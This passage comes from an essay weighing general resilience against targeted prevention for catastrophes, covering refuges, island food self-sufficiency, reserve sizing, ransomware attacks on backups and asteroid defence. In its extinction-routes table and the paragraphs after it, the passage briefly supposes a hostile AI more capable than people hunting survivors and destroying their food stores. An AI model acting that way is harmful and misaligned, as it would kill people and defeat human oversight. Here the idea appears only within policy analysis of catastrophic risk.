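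Nick Beckstead argued in the same year that more refuges would add little. Submarine crews, isolated peoples and the occupants of existing shelters already stand a chance of surviving most catastrophes. A new refuge would save humanity only if it protected its occupants from a disaster that killed all those people, and if the survivors could then rebuild. Few imaginable disasters are severe enough to kill everyone else but mild enough to allow rebuilding.

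Investing in whole islands may be better, because it would also save many people in less extreme disasters. In 2022 Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island nations and found that a few, including Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, could probably feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter. These countries already have farms, doctors and governments, but they import much of their fuel and machinery, so their survival would depend on preparing for the loss of trade.

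### Resilience has to be a certain size

Critics of broad resilience can point out that nobody can buy an unspecified amount of it. The hospital director has to order a particular quantity of fuel, and justifying thirty days' worth requires a scenario in which the power is out for a month. Military planners have the same difficulty. Pentagon officials, whose scenario planning Fitzsimmons studied, use imagined future wars to decide what forces the country needs. Somebody also chose how severe to make the meta-scenario used by American emergency planners, the "severe but plausible" events used by British banks, and the case of 150 million tonnes of soot often used in research on resilient food.

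Supporters can reply that they need to know how long a loss might last but not what would cause it. Suppose each extra day of fuel costs the hospital £2,000 a year and a day without power does £10 million of harm. Another day's supply is worth buying if the yearly chance of a power cut long enough to need it, whether from a storm, a cyberattack or anything else, is above one in 5,000.

She still needs the one-in-5,000 estimate. For short power cuts, she can look at past records. Her city has no records of a thirty-day cut, so she would probably have to imagine what could cause one and estimate how likely that was. The reply works well for ordinary disruption and much less well for tail risks. A large reserve may still be justified if it is cheap, but the size she chooses will depend partly on which disasters she has been able to imagine.

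### General capacity can be the wrong capacity

A capability that helps in most disasters can do harm in others. A city that can evacuate quickly will save lives in a hurricane. But after a nuclear explosion, people close to the fallout are usually safer indoors for the first day, and a fast evacuation would put them on the roads when the radiation was worst. The US government has recognised that this case needs its own plans. HSToday's *Emergency Response Capability Gaps Hindering Preparation for No Notice Catastrophic Attacks* describes the separate strategy that the Department of Homeland Security kept for a terrorist nuclear bomb, which listed gaps for FEMA to close.

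A useful capability may be in the wrong place. A GAO study of selected states found that their ability to respond to disasters varied widely, so some counties can have almost no capacity even when the national total is respectable. General measures can also add new dangers. Cooke notes that safety features make a system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail, and that managers who feel protected may take more risks. Liu and his co-authors criticized remedies for single hazards on similar grounds, so both kinds of preparation can make people complacent.

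A crisis portfolio would expose many of these bad fits. If it included both a hurricane and a nuclear explosion, officials would see that they need a way to tell people to stay indoors as well as an evacuation plan.

### Enemies who adapt, and disasters nobody survives

Human attackers, unlike storms, look for the weak point in a plan. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94 per cent of organisations hit by ransomware in the past year reported that the attackers had tried to compromise their backups. Attackers target backups because they are about as general a protection as a computer system can have, and work after a fire, a fault or a mistake. Defenders can keep a copy offline, but to think of doing so they have to imagine what an intelligent opponent would try next.

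The problem is worse for extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to kill everyone could anticipate survival plans and work to defeat them. They sort the ways a catastrophe could reach the last survivors roughly as follows.

| How it would reach everyone | Example | What might protect survivors |
|---|---|---|
| It affects every place people could live | A deadly gamma-ray burst | Perhaps settlements on other planets one day |
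| People carry it with them | An engineered virus | Isolated, self-sufficient refuges |
| Someone hunts the survivors | A hostile AI | Very little, though refuges might help |
| It ruins the environment | Nuclear or asteroid winter | Food that needs little sunlight, and refuges |
| It removes an ability people need in the long run | A collapse with no recovery | Help for survivors to rebuild |

Resilience helps considerably against the fourth kind of danger but hardly at all against the first. Food stores would probably fail against a hostile AI much more capable than people, because it could find and destroy them. In the formula, e would be close to 1 and extremely hard to halve. Nearly all the money should then go to prevention or to stopping the AI before it became that powerful.

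General preparation could still help at the earlier stage, as the players in RAND's exercise on an AI attack concluded. A society that can keep its hospitals and water supplies running during a cyberattack has more time to find out who is responsible. But this helps only if the attack starts small enough for people to notice and respond.

### When prevention is the better purchase

A defence against one route to disaster is better than a general measure if that route accounts for enough of the total risk. Asteroids show how effective a targeted defence can be. Astronomers have found more than 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across and can calculate whether any of them will hit the Earth in the next century. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. With decades of warning,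 people may be able to prevent an impact, so no food programme could do as much about the risk from large asteroids.

Prevention also avoids losses that resilience only limits. If a war or pandemic never begins, nobody dies in its first weeks, and the government does not have to ration food. A programme that kept every survivor of a nuclear war alive through the nuclear winter would not have saved the people killed by the bombs. Supporters of resilience who compare it only with doing nothing overlook this difference.

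But prevention requires someone to know the danger and have a way to stop it. Nobody can yet prevent a very large volcanic eruption, and a country that stays out of a nuclear war cannot stop others from fighting one. New Zealand can mainly choose how well to prepare for the years without sunlight or imports that would follow. Asteroid detection would add very little protection against these events, but being able to grow food in the cold would help whether a volcano or burning cities blocked the sun.
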